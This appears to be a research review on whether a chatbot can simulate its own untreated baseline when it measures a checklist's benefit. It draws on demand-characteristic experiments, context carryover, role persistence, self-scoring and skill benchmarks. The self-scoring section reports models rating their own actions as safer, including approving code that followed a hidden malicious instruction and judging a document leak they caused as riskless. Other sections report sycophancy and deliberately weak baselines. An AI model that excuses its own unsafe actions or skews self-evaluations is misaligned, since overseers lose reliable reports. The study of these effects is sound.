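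The three experiments with two versions of a question most resemble the agency's prompt, but the evidence from them alone is weaker. Their effects shrank by 15% on average, which could be chance (*p* = 0.15). The main exception was a question about opening an opioid addiction clinic either two miles or a quarter of a mile from the respondent's home. In one sample, the effect of distance was 77% *larger* among people who answered both versions. Without that result, the average reduction was 23% and statistically significant.

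Answering twice may reduce the effects because people try to stay consistent with their first answer. In the three before-and-after experiments, Jordan and colleagues also asked people whether their opinion had changed. Answering twice reduced the effects by 54% among people who described their own change correctly, but by only 2% among the rest. Jordan and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because the treatment affected who answered correctly.

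A model writing its second review has the first one in its context, so something like consistency could also make its two reviews too similar. But the people in these surveys gave their own opinion each time and weren't asked to show a difference, whereas the agency has told the model that one review should be naive and the other improved.

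## How cues about the expected result shape the answers

The letting agency's prompt reveals which of the two reviews is supposed to be better. In experiments on people, psychologists call such cues *demand characteristics*. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, defined them as all the cues that convey an experimental hypothesis to a participant. They include rumours about the study, how researchers recruit people, the laboratory and the procedure itself. In an example similar to the agency's prompt, Orne wrote that if people take a test twice with a treatment in between, "even the dullest college student is aware that some change is expected".

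Orne thought that people act on these cues, mostly without realising it, because they want to be good subjects and to help the study succeed. They also tolerate tedious tasks. In informal trials with three or four people per group, participants added random digits, 224 sums to a sheet, then tore each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces. They tended to continue for several hours. Afterwards they described the task as an endurance test or something similar.

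Cues can even produce an effect without the treatment. Researchers had reported striking effects of *sensory deprivation*, or spending hours with little to see or hear. Orne suspected that release forms and a "panic button" caused some of them. In his experiment, people spent four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich, so they experienced little deprivation. One group had a panic button. The other group, of ten people, had no button, and the experimenters told them they were controls. The groups differed in the predicted direction on 13 of 14 measures, and the combined difference would be very unlikely by chance alone (*p* = 0.001, one-tailed). Some of the difference may come from the word "control" and some from the missing button, since the experiment changed both. The agency's naive review has a label similar to "control".

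Cues about the expected result can affect a language model's answers even if it has no wish to help science. The model writes text that is likely in its context, and in published before-and-after comparisons, the "before" is presumably nearly always the worse one. Telling the model that an improved review will follow could therefore make it more likely to write a weak first review.

Cues don't always distort the gain, though. Orne (1969), in *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, argues that they matter only when they interact with the effect under study. If a prompt that looks like a test makes both reviews more thorough by the same amount, the errors cancel out. The gain changes only if the cues affect the two reviews differently, as words like "naive" and "improved" seem likely to do.

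### People who fake the treatment

Orne mainly studied hypnosis, where the effects of the treatment are hard to separate from those of expectations because most people have some idea of how a hypnotised person behaves. He added a comparison group of *simulators* by asking people who couldn't enter hypnosis to pretend they had. A second experimenter then tested everyone without knowing who was pretending. The simulators got no special training, so they had to work out from the available cues what a hypnotised person would do. They could deceive even well-trained hypnotists.

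If simulators behave just like hypnotised people, the cues could account for the behaviour. Orne warns that the match doesn't prove the cues caused it, because hypnosis may produce a real effect that people can also fake. Only a difference between the two groups is persuasive evidence for hypnosis. He calls the simulators *quasi-controls*, since they reveal weaknesses in an experiment's design but can't measure the effect of the treatment.

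A self-simulated baseline reverses Orne's design. His simulators hadn't received the treatment and acted as if they had, while the agency's model has the checklist and acts as if it doesn't. The agency also subtracts the simulated score from the treated score, and Orne ruled out using his simulators that way.

The agency could use the method in its original direction by opening a chat without the checklist and asking for "an expert review based on a professional checklist". If these reviews found as many of the marked clauses as reviews written with the real checklist, the checklist's ten points might be adding very little.

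Orne also describes a *non-experiment*, in which people hear an explanation of the procedure and then respond as if they had been through it. The agency could do something similar by removing the contract and the checklist from its prompt and asking a fresh chat what the two reviews would probably score. If the chat answered 5 and 9, matching the original scores, this would show only that those scores could have come from the wording of the prompt.

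### Holding back before hypnosis

The closest human parallel to a self-simulated baseline is a person who takes a test awake, knowing that hypnosis comes next. Zamansky, Scharf and Brightbill (1964) compared people who knew this with people who didn't. They measured word recognition thresholds, the weakest presentation of a word that someone can still recognise. Evans and Orne (1965) report in *Motivation, performance, and hypnosis* that the people who knew about the hypnosis did worse, but they don't report the size of the difference.

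Neither group had been hypnotised yet, so the difference seems to come from knowing about the next condition. The agency would create the same situation by asking for a naive review now and promising a checklist for later. If expecting hypnosis lowers the waking score, hypnosis will seem to improve performance even when it has no effect.

Orne (1966), in *Hypnosis, motivation and compliance*, describes how people who think a researcher wants to show that hypnosis improves performance can produce that result by doing worse when awake, without doing any better under hypnosis. He also cites several studies in which people with the right motivation did better awake than they had under hypnosis. However, the researchers in those studies motivated people differently in the two conditions, so the results don't show that anyone had been holding back.

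In Evans and Orne's experiment, 60 students took four tests both awake and under hypnosis, half of them starting awake and half starting under hypnosis. One test measured how long they could hold out an arm with a 2½-pound weight on the hand. When awake, students who had already been tested under hypnosis held out for less time than those who were tested awake first (*p* < 0.05). Evans and Orne suggest that the students expected hypnosis to help and produced the difference by lowering their waking scores.

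Arm fatigue is another possible explanation, since the two rounds were only about 20 minutes apart. Evans and Orne argue against it mainly from a test of grip strength, but their account of that test contradicts itself about which order gave the higher waking scores. Their own explanation is also hard to apply to the students who were tested awake first. This group had the higher waking endurance, even though it also knew about the hypnosis, because all the students had learned to enter hypnosis at the start of the session. Without a group that knew nothing about hypnosis, there is no way to tell whether these students also held back a little.

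Pain researchers later argued about the same idea. Stam and Spanos proposed a *holdback effect* in experiments where people receive suggestions for pain relief first while awake and then under hypnosis. On their account, people respond less than fully to the waking suggestions so that they can report less pain under hypnosis.

In *Instructional set and the relative efficacy of hypnotic and waking analgesia*, Spanos, MacDonald and Gwynn (1988) gave the same people a hypnotic and a waking treatment for pain, and varied what people heard beforehand about which worked better. When the information was ambiguous, pain tolerance rose more under hypnosis. When people heard that the waking treatment was more effective, tolerance rose equally in both, so the message removed the advantage of hypnosis but didn't reverse it. What people expected therefore affected the measured difference. But the treatments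 could have become equal because people did better awake or because they did worse under hypnosis, and only the first would suggest that people given the ambiguous information had been holding back when awake.

Jacobs, Kurtz and Strube (1995), in *Hypnotic Analgesia, Expectancy Effects, and Choice of Design*, tested the holdback effect with stricter controls. They chose 36 people who were highly susceptible to hypnosis. Everyone went through three 60-second immersions in painfully cold water, the first without any treatment. For the other two immersions, the groups received:

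- waking suggestions, then hypnosis
- waking suggestions both times
- hypnosis, then waking suggestions

If people hold back, the first waking suggestions should relieve less pain in the group that gets hypnosis next than in the group that gets waking suggestions again. Jacobs and colleagues found no support for this, or for a similar effect in the reverse order. Their groups averaged 12 people, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

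The evidence that people deliberately produce weak baselines is therefore mixed, and the best-controlled of these experiments goes against the idea. The participants also had to guess what the researcher wanted, whereas the agency's prompt explicitly asks the model for a naive review.

### The cues in a two-answer prompt

Someone who asks a model for both answers may include several cues at once. The last column of this table contains predictions, not measured effects:

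| Cue | Example | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | "naive" and "improved" | A weak first review and a strong second one |
| Order | "first…, then…" | Progress from one review to the next |
| Request for a comparison | "show me what the checklist changes" | Visible differences, even if the checklist changes little |
| Praise of the treatment | "our proven checklist" | Omissions that the checklist would have prevented |
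| The user's authorship | "the checklist I wrote" | A result that pleases its author |
| Request for scores | "score each out of ten" | A higher second score |

The labels differ from the other cues because they are also instructions. Orne took care to avoid this in an experiment on lie detectors. He thought that people in an experiment will obviously do what they are told, so showing it "would prove little". One group heard that only habitual liars and psychopaths can beat the machine, and the other heard that intelligent, mature people can. Orne expected the first group to hope that the machine would catch them and the second to hope that it wouldn't. Both groups then had the same task of hiding a number.

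After one round, half the people in each group, chosen at random, heard that the machine had caught them, and the rest heard that it hadn't. In the next round, people who had heard the result they hoped for showed smaller skin responses to the number they were hiding, which made them harder to detect. The same feedback had opposite effects on the two groups, which had received different background information but no instruction to react differently.

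By this standard, a weak naive review is uninformative, because the agency asked for a naive review and the model may have exaggerated the naivety. Changing the labels to "review A" and "review B" would remove that instruction, but the model would still know that only one review should use the checklist. Neutral labels could also help whoever scores the reviews, which is a separate problem.

Very obvious cues, like the agency's prompt, can have the opposite effect. Orne noticed that people who become fully aware of what an experimenter expects may "lean over backwards to be honest", and so bias their answers the other way. He suspected that the most powerful cues convey the purpose of an experiment effectively but not obviously.

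Models sometimes overcorrect in a similar way, though perhaps for a different reason. GPT-4.1 did so in Christian and Mazor's disputes when the user asked it not to be sycophantic. If the agency added "be honest and don't exaggerate the difference" to its prompt, the naive review might become too good, which would make the measured gain too small.

### Following a hypothesis and siding with the user

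Sycophancy is easy to confuse with a response to demand characteristics. A sycophantic answer depends on who the user is or what the user believes. A model could also respond to demand characteristics by shifting its answers towards the result the study seems designed to find, whatever the user thinks of it. The two usually coincide, because the person who wrote a checklist tends to hope it works.

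They come apart in a prompt like this one:

> Head office set up this comparison to show that the checklist improves reviews. Personally, I think it's useless.

A model that sides with the user would write two similar reviews, while one that follows the study's hypothesis would make the second review clearly better. Christian and Mazor's disputes tested only sycophancy, because they contained no cues about an expected result.

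*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes minimising demand effects in a list of principles from human experiments, but its own experiments do not test whether models guess the hypothesis. They vary factors such as the model's persona and the format of its answers.

One of their comparisons is still useful here. They had four models make 25 decisions about dividing points between two accounts or two people, and measured how consistent the decisions were with each other. In the standard version, the models made one decision at a time, with the earlier ones still in context. Putting all 25 questions in a single prompt made two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, less consistent, but had no significant effect on GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

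The format of a prompt can therefore change a model's answers even if nothing in the prompt suggests which answer should be better. If the agency found that its naive reviews were worse than independent ones, it couldn't conclude that the model was responding to the expected result. It would need to keep the two-review format and change only the expectation. For example, half of the prompts could say that the checklist should help, and the other half that such checklists tend to distract reviewers. If the naive reviews were better with the second set of prompts, the expectation would be the likely cause.

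Giving a model the hypothesis does little harm when nobody is trying to measure an effect. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests draft studies on simulated participants, who see the research question and both the treatment and control materials. But the tool searches their reasoning for questions that people could misread, and a question can be confusing whether or not the reader knows the study's purpose.

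### The case for revealing the design

Gui and Toubia argue that researchers should often tell a model about the experiment. In a study of real shoppers, the shoppers and the shop exist before anyone sets a price, and assigning prices at random keeps everything else equal on average. A simulated shopper exists only in the model's response to a prompt, so the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, and what it fills in may depend on the price.

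In the grocery experiment, when the product's price was higher, GPT-4o mini also simulated higher competitor prices, a higher price at the shopper's last purchase, and a longer shelf life. These may well rise with price in ordinary shopping data, but they should stay the same in an experiment on price.

For a human benchmark, Gui and Toubia surveyed 1,000 Americans and excluded nine who failed attention checks. Each person said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a price chosen randomly from 11 options, ranging from zero to twice the regular price. The model answered 50 times for every product and price. People were less willing to buy as prices rose, without the initial increase seen in the simulated demand.

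Adding details to the prompt to fix this can cause new errors, such as making simulated shoppers focus more on one price than real shoppers do. Gui and Toubia told the model that a competitor of Coca-Cola cost $8.26, the same as Coca-Cola's regular price. The simulated shoppers then bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more.

In another test, the model's predictions had an average error of 0.225 when it was given 14 demographic facts about each shopper. Adding a score for how freely the person spends money reduced the error to 0.097. Adding further psychological measures raised it again, to 0.203 with 25 facts. The model may have given the extra facts more weight than they have in people's decisions.

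According to Gui and Toubia, the underlying problem is ambiguity. They describe a prompting strategy as a function *s* that turns a question into a prompt. The strategy is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers produce the same prompt:

*s*(*q*₁) = *s*(*q*₂), although the answers to *q*₁ and *q*₂ differ

No model can then answer both questions correctly, however capable it is. In their example, *Y* is the purchase and *D* is the price. A prompt that only states a price could mean either P(*Y* | do(*D*)), the chance of a purchase when someone sets the price deliberately, or P(*Y* | *D*), the chance of a purchase when the price happens to be at that level, perhaps because everything in the shop is expensive.

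Their solution is to state that the price is random and give its range. This improved predictions by 1% to more than 60% across the models they tested. For GPT-4o mini, average error fell by a quarter, from 0.532 to 0.397, but its predictions were still off by about 40 percentage points on average.

Fine-tuning on the survey helped much more, and revealing the design added to the benefit. The error on products left out of training was 0.134 when neither the training nor the test prompts mentioned the design, and 0.113 when both did. The difference was larger when Gui and Toubia mixed irrelevant Amazon purchase records into the training data, with errors of 0.233 without the design and 0.120 with it.

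In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) warn that a model may miss how a treatment is supposed to work if researchers hide the experiment's design from it. If they reveal the design, the model may give too much weight to artificial features of the experiment.

### From shoppers to contract reviews

Gui and Toubia's argument about ambiguity applies to the word "naive", which could mean a beginner or this model without the checklist. A more precise request would describe the untreated condition in full, such as "the answer you would give in a new chat that contained only this contract and the words 'please review this'", though the model would still have the checklist in its context.

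The argument also raises a problem for independent runs. A bare contract might lead the model to assume the user is a tenant, while a letting agency's checklist might suggest that the user works for the landlord. The two reviews would then differ in whose interests they protect as well as in their use of the ten points.

If the agency wants to know what happens when staff paste in the checklist, the change of perspective is part of the effect. If it wants to know only the effect of the ten points, it can say in both chats that the user works for a letting agency, though the model might give that detail too much weight, as with the competitor's price. The agency can add this detail to separate chats, so the change of perspective isn't a reason to simulate the baseline.

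The improvement in GPT-4o mini's predictions is even weaker support for a self-simulated baseline. Each request covered only one price, so the model never produced both conditions in one context.

Besides revealing different information, Gui and Toubia's two prompts gave the model different roles. It was a customer in the first and an expert predicting what customers do in the second, where the model was also told that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the randomisation. Some of the improvement may have come from this change of role. Jiang and colleagues also got more accurate simulations of students when the model predicted a student's errors before writing an answer. The agency's prompt is more like Gui and Toubia's first prompt, since the model has to play the untreated reviewer.

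Gui and Toubia tested only what happens when an experiment reveals its design without revealing the hoped-for result. Saying that a price is chosen at random between two limits doesn't favour any particular result, whereas calling the reviews "naive" and "improved" indicates which one should win. Gui and Toubia's result therefore gives no reason to think that demand characteristics are harmless.

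They also measured errors in the purchase probability at each price. As Li found, more realistic answers don't guarantee a more accurate estimate of the effect. If the real chance of a purchase falls from 60% to 40% when the price goes up, a model that predicts 10% at both prices is off by 50 and 30 points. A model that predicts 50% at both is off by only 10 points each time, but it still predicts no effect of price.

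Gui and Toubia were also trying to replace an expensive survey of 1,000 people, so even a rough simulation could be worth having. Persson and colleagues point out that an experiment on simulated people gives the right answer only if certain assumptions hold, whereas a randomised experiment on real people is valid by design. When they applied language models to a large archive of headline tests, the raw outputs recovered only 39% of the effect on people, and correcting this required data from real people. For the agency, the equivalent of a real person is a new chat with the same model, which costs very little.

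## How the first answer affects later answers and scores

Once the letting agency's chatbot has written the naive review, that review is in its context while it writes the improved review and scores them both. If it writes the improved review first, that review is in its context while it writes the naive one. This carryover can raise or lower the gain in either order.

If the naive review comes first, the model writes the improved review right after its own weak example. If the naive review doesn't mention the break clause, the improved one may not mention it either, which would make the treated score too low. But the model could also use the naive review as a draft and correct it. That may work better than starting from nothing, which would make the treated score too high.

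If the improved review comes first, the model can see it while writing the naive one. It can copy findings from the improved review, which makes the baseline too good. It can also avoid those findings, including some it would normally have made, which makes the baseline too weak.

| Order | Second review copies the first | Second review departs from the first |
|---|---|---|
| Naive first | Improved review too weak, gain too small | Improved review benefits from a draft, gain too large |
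| Improved first | Naive review too good, gain too small | Naive review too weak, gain too large |

In either order, copying the first review shrinks the gain and departing from it inflates the gain. So the agency can't rule out carryover just because it gets the same gain after swapping the order. Most of the relevant experiments are about copying.

### Copying from an earlier answer

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models make more mistakes when their context already contains their own mistakes. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. In every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy in turn 100. A reply counted as correct if the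 model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate after a hundred turns of correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models are trained to produce likely text, and another error is a likely continuation of a history full of errors. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were an exception, with accuracy that held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

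Reasoning may not always protect a model from the effect of earlier wrong answers. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a small reasoning budget. They put five wrong answers into the model's earlier turns and asked the same question again. Accuracy fell by an average of 37% on 43 geometry problems, where all three models did worse, and by 36% on programming problems. The agency's model would have only one weak answer in its context. For three small open-weight models, one wrong answer lowered accuracy by 10% to 42%, and five lowered it by 24% to 62%.

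In both studies, the user gave no sign that the earlier answers were wrong. The agency's prompt discourages the model from repeating the first review's flaws by calling that review naive and asking for a better one. That may not be enough, since prompting Sinha's models to check their own answers didn't completely remove the effect. Deleting the earlier turns did reduce it. Just asking a model to imagine that the text is gone failed in Christian and Mazor's redaction test.

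Models also copy good answers, so a naive review written after an improved one could reuse its findings. Nam and colleagues showed models a correct but unusual solution to each of five programming problems. For a problem about rearranging three letters, the sample solution listed the answer for every possible arrangement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced the list exactly. Without the samples, it wrote 13, 3, 27, 45 and 8 different solutions in 50 attempts at each problem. When five of its earlier turns contained the sample, the number fell to 1, 1, 1 and 4 on the first four problems but rose to 16 on the fifth. This evidence is indirect, because Nam and colleagues did not ask the models to write a worse solution the second time.

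The closest evidence on open-ended writing comes from role-playing chatbots. In *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026) rewrote the chatbot's side of five long conversations to be better or worse and left the user's side unchanged. Four models then continued each version. Compared with continuations of the original history, continuations scored about 0.21 points higher out of 5 after the better history and 0.13 lower after the worse one.

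If contract reviews behave similarly, a weak naive review will make a later improved review worse, and a strong improved review will make a later naive one better, so the measured gain will be too small in either order. The figures don't apply directly to contract reviews, because these models continued from more than one earlier reply and were compared with an ordinary history, not an empty context.

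### Roles that outlast the request

The word "naive" can also prompt the model to play a role. If the model stays in that role, the improved review will be worse, and how much worse depends on how the role affects accuracy.

In 2023, Salewski and colleagues reported that models answered questions better when playing an expert on the subject than an expert on something else. Later tests give less support to expert roles but suggest that ignorant roles can make answers worse. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) gave six models 498 difficult multiple-choice questions and ran each question 25 times under each prompt. The roles included a layperson, a young child, and a toddler "who thinks the moon is made of cheese".

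All three roles lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini on graduate-level science questions. The toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn't Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert*. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an odd exception, scoring about 10 percentage points higher on the science questions as a young child. Expert roles reliably helped only Gemini 2.0 Flash, and only on one of the two sets of questions. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports that an expert role harmed a reasoning model more than a random role did.

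Of these roles, the layperson is closest to a naive reviewer. Playing it would make the agency's improved review worse only if the model stayed in the role after the second request, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

*Modeling Complex Behaviors* (Jia, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested a switch between opposite roles within a conversation, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that handles text and images. On a personality questionnaire, the model scored 4.0 out of 5 for openness to experience with no role and 1.0 in a role with low openness. When it took on the same low-openness role after one exchange in a highly open role, it scored 2.3, so the new role still had an effect, but a weaker one.

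Jia and colleagues conclude that accuracy also reflects both roles. But on one measure from a visual reasoning test, the model got 14% right as an extravert, 24% as an introvert, and 30% when it switched from introvert to extravert. A simple blend of the two roles would fall between 14% and 24%. So the first role seems to matter, but not in a way that would let the agency predict the size or even the direction of its effect.

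A model can also keep a role after its instructions are removed. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) studied an agent called Paul, built on Claude Opus 4.5. A bug had removed Paul's description from the system prompt whenever a session resumed, but left the conversation in place. Fraile Navarro reproduced this deliberately. The agent treated Paul as someone else in none of the 20 sessions resumed after a rich conversation with a person, but in 8 of the 10 resumed after a single automated status check.

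The text a model wrote in a role can therefore keep the role going for a while. Similarly, in *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play in story worlds, a model without a description of its character first inferred the character from the scenes already played, then drifted away from it as the story continued. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that seven models gradually returned to their default behaviour over long dialogues, even though nobody had removed their roles.

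The agency's improved review comes immediately after the naive one, so the naive role has little time to fade. But the request for an improved review is a new instruction that contradicts that role, and Fraile Navarro's agent received no such instruction. That experiment also measured which identity the agent adopted, not how well it did its work.

### Scoring in the same conversation

The agency's prompt ends with "Score each out of ten", so the model grades two reviews that it has just written. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, studied how this affects a model's judgement by having ten models rate code changes, emails and other actions. In the neutral condition, the action appeared in the user's message in a fresh context. In the other conditions, it appeared as the model's own output, either earlier in the conversation or in the same response as the rating.

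Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it was presented as their own, which Khullar and colleagues call *self-attribution bias*. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files when the code was presented as its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 after it had leaked the document in a simulation. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason had no consistent effect.

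Poor work benefited most. When models rated code in a fresh context, a working solution got a higher rating than a broken one about 99% of the time. When they wrote and rated the code in one response, as the agency's model does with its reviews, that share fell to 89%.

If the same thing happens with contracts, the naive review's score will rise more than the improved review's. Suppose the reviews deserve 5 and 9, but the model gives them 7 and 9. The measured gain is then 2 instead of 4. However, Khullar's models weren't asked to write bad code. The agency's model sees the words "naive" and "improved" when it scores, and these could easily outweigh any leniency towards its own work.

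### Reviewing in a fresh session

The obvious remedy is to score the reviews in a new chat. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a related method for finding errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 documents (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions.

Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of reported problems that match a planted error, with recall *R*, the share of planted errors that the review finds:

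F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A review needs both high precision and high recall to score well, since it could reach perfect recall by objecting to every line. Real problems that Song hadn't planted counted as false alarms, which may be one reason the scores are low.

| Review condition | F1 | *p*, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the finished piece | 28.6% | – |
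| Same session, first review | 27.1% | 0.26 |
| Fresh session, with the original request too | 23.8% | 0.057 |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% | 0.004 |

In the first version of the study, a single review in the same session scored about 24.5%, significantly below the fresh session. Song later found that one of the three runs behind that figure was unreliable. The descriptions of 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the results file, so they might not be real model output. Without that run, the difference is only 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance. The fresh session ranked first in only one of the three runs.

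In the clearest result, a second review in the same session did worse than one in a fresh session. The model had its first review in context, and its precision was lower, so it seems to have added false alarms. But even in this comparison, the two conditions also differed in the language of the reviews.

Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), also points out that the fresh reviewer saw only the finished piece, while the reviewer in the original session could also see the request that had produced it. A fresh reviewer that saw the request too scored lower than either, although none of the differences in score was significant. A new chat may therefore help less if the agency pastes in its whole prompt along with the reviews.

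In the follow-up, one review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two separate reviews by Claude. The mixed pair's advantage over two reviews by the strongest other model was not significant, so some of the benefit may have come from that model's ability. This gives the agency a modest reason to have a second model check the reviews as well.

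### A test that found no self-preference

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) looked for favouritism in a different task. They collected drafts that broke a simple rule, such as a requirement to write everything in capitals, and a correction for each. A program confirmed that the correction fixed the problem without breaking another rule. They then asked the model that had written the draft, in its original conversation, whether to accept the correction, and asked a different model the same question in a new conversation.

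Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected good corrections 15.3% of the time, and fresh models rejected good corrections 20.4% of the time. The difference of −5.1 percentage points could be chance (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), but the models that wrote the drafts clearly weren't much more attached to them than other models were. When they did reject a correction, they nearly always objected to a flaw in it and hardly ever said they preferred the original.

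The comparison is less controlled than Khullar's because the fresh judge was always a different model. The four author models all had rejection rates close to 15%, but the fresh judges' rates ranged from 8.8% to 43.6%. Strict fresh judges could have hidden some favouritism by the author models. Guey and Bougault also used mid-tier models and say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points.

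The two results are compatible, because a model may accept a specific correction to its work but still score the uncorrected work too highly. Accepting a correction means judging one small change, whereas a score out of ten leaves much more room for leniency. The agency asks for scores, so Khullar's experiment is closer to its case. Neither study tested a model that had written one answer badly on purpose.

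### What the scorer is told

A fresh scorer can still be biased if the agency passes on the labels. Ye and colleagues (2024) call it *refinement-aware bias* when a model grades an answer differently because it knows the answer has been refined. A label like "improved" gives the scorer the same kind of information.

Newer experiments have mostly varied labels about who wrote an answer, and these labels had little effect. In Khullar's neutral condition, telling a model that it or another model had written the code usually changed its average rating by less than half a point out of 10. In Guey and Bougault's small pilot, two models accepted 44.3% of good corrections when the prompt attributed the draft to the judge and 43.5% when it attributed the draft to another AI model.

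The labels "naive" and "improved" may still bias the scores. Knowing who wrote a review reveals little about its quality, but "improved" implies which review should win. An invented earlier score also hints at quality, and it lowered the grades given by Kapetanovic's judges.

Removing the labels may not be enough if the scorer sees both reviews together, because a naive review might look worse beside an improved one than it would alone. The agency can avoid this by giving the scorer each review in a separate chat, along with the contract.

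### Why blind scoring can't repair a bad baseline

Let *e*_T and *e*_B be the errors that a scorer makes on the treated and baseline reviews because of their labels. The measured gain is then

(*T̂* + *e*_T) − (*B̂* + *e*_B) = (*T̂* − *B̂*) + (*e*_T − *e*_B)

If removing the labels eliminates both scoring errors, the remaining difference is *T̂* − *B̂*. This is the correct difference between the two sets of reviews the scorer received, but it still contains every error that arose when the model wrote them.

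In the earlier invented example, the true gain was 8, and the shared-context reviews passed on 45 contracts for the naive version and 72 for the improved one. Suppose a lawyer who sees the labels is a little hard on the naive reviews and generous to the improved ones, and passes 41 and 76. The gain then appears to be 35. Without labels, the lawyer passes 45 and 72, and the gain falls to 27. Blind scoring removes 8 points of error, but the measured gain is still 19 points too high.

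A more careful lawyer wouldn't help, because fair grading can't restore a clause that the naive review left out. The lawyer may also be able to tell which review is which with the labels hidden, since a review that follows the checklist's ten points in order is easy to recognise.

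## Running a real baseline and measuring the error of a simulated one

Blind scoring can't repair a bad baseline, so the letting agency needs a good one. It should review each contract several times in new chats, with and without the checklist, keeping the model, the settings and the rest of the request the same. The request should be worded as the agency's staff would normally word it, and the scorer should get the reviews without labels.

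Some tools carry memory from one session to the next, so a new chat isn't always a fresh context. Claude Code, for example, reloads notes that the agent wrote for itself in earlier sessions, so an untreated run could read notes from a treated run. Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SkillBuffBench*, describe a planned test of agent skills with strict rules to prevent this. Each run without memory gets a new working folder and a new session, and shares no history, cached files or saved notes with other runs. Afterwards, the researchers collect the output and put nothing where a later run could read it. They also use the same task prompt in every condition, and it never names a skill.

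Both conditions should run at about the same time, in case the provider changes something in between. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the researchers started each model's conditions 20 to 45 seconds apart, so any such change would have affected all of them.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting the model's randomness (its *temperature*) to zero and running each review only once, because a zero temperature changes what the evaluation measures. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its probability of being right is spread evenly across the questions, from one third to one. It scores 67% on average at its normal temperature. At zero it always gives its more likely answer, so it averages 75%.

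### Two benchmarks with real baselines

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) compared agents with and without skills on 87 tasks in eight fields. Each run took place in a fresh container (an isolated environment with the same files and tools), and a fixed test script scored the result. The study tested 18 configurations, each pairing a model with a *harness* (the program that runs it as an agent), with three runs planned for each task in each condition. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 configurations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

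The gain was far smaller in *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which also used separate runs. Han and colleagues took 98 public skills for software engineering and had a model write ten tasks for each. In each of four configurations, they ran every task once with the skill and once without, starting from identical containers. Over these 3,920 pairs of runs, the average share of checks passed was 76.6% without the skill and 76.9% with it. Both runs had the same result in 69.2% of the pairs.

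Only four skills helped significantly, and two did harm. If no skill had any effect, 98 tests at the 5% level could produce about five significant results, so some of these six may be false alarms. The effect of the most helpful skill, which covers a software library called Viper, is probably real. The skill raised the score from 59.6% to 77.3% and helped in all four configurations. Agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill, but in only 20 of the 40 runs without the skill.

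One of the harmful skills lowered the score by 17 points. A self-simulated baseline could easily hide harm like this, because the harm would show only if the model wrote a "naive" answer better than its "improved" one.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference between the two benchmarks. Reviewers for SkillsBench rejected tasks on which the two conditions showed no measurable difference, so its average describes tasks where skills could affect the result. Han's agents already passed most checks without help. The agency should therefore test the kinds of contract it normally handles, and keep those on which the checklist made no difference in the test set.

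### What separate runs don't fix

*What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, November 2026) audits 8,769 public runs from SkillsBench, grouped into 1,531 cells, each pairing one task with one configuration. The average score was 26.48% without skills and 44.07% with them. These averages are lower than the published ones, but the audit covered a different set of configurations and counted unscored timeouts as failures.

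Skills made no difference to the score in 727 cells, almost half of the total. In 519 of these, every run failed in both conditions, and in another 139 every run passed. The average gain of 17.6 points is therefore a poor guide to what a skill does for a typical task.

Some of the gain also came from the grading. On three tasks, the skill supplied a rule or definition that the test script enforced but the task description left out. One script accepted a distance only if it was within 0.01 km of the reference value. Zhang and Long tried three calculation methods, and the only one that passed was given in the skill but not in the task description. These three tasks accounted for 4% of the cells but 17% of the total gain, and leaving them out lowered the average gain to 15.3 points. The agency would have the same problem if its lawyer gave marks for using the checklist's headings, which untreated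 reviews couldn't be expected to use.

The untreated runs weren't always free of skills. In OpenHands, one of the harnesses, 4 of the 6 "no-skill" runs examined listed 48 built-in skills. Most of the treated runs in that harness listed the same ones, so the comparison there may still be fair. But "no skill" meant something different in other harnesses.

### Gains and losses from noise

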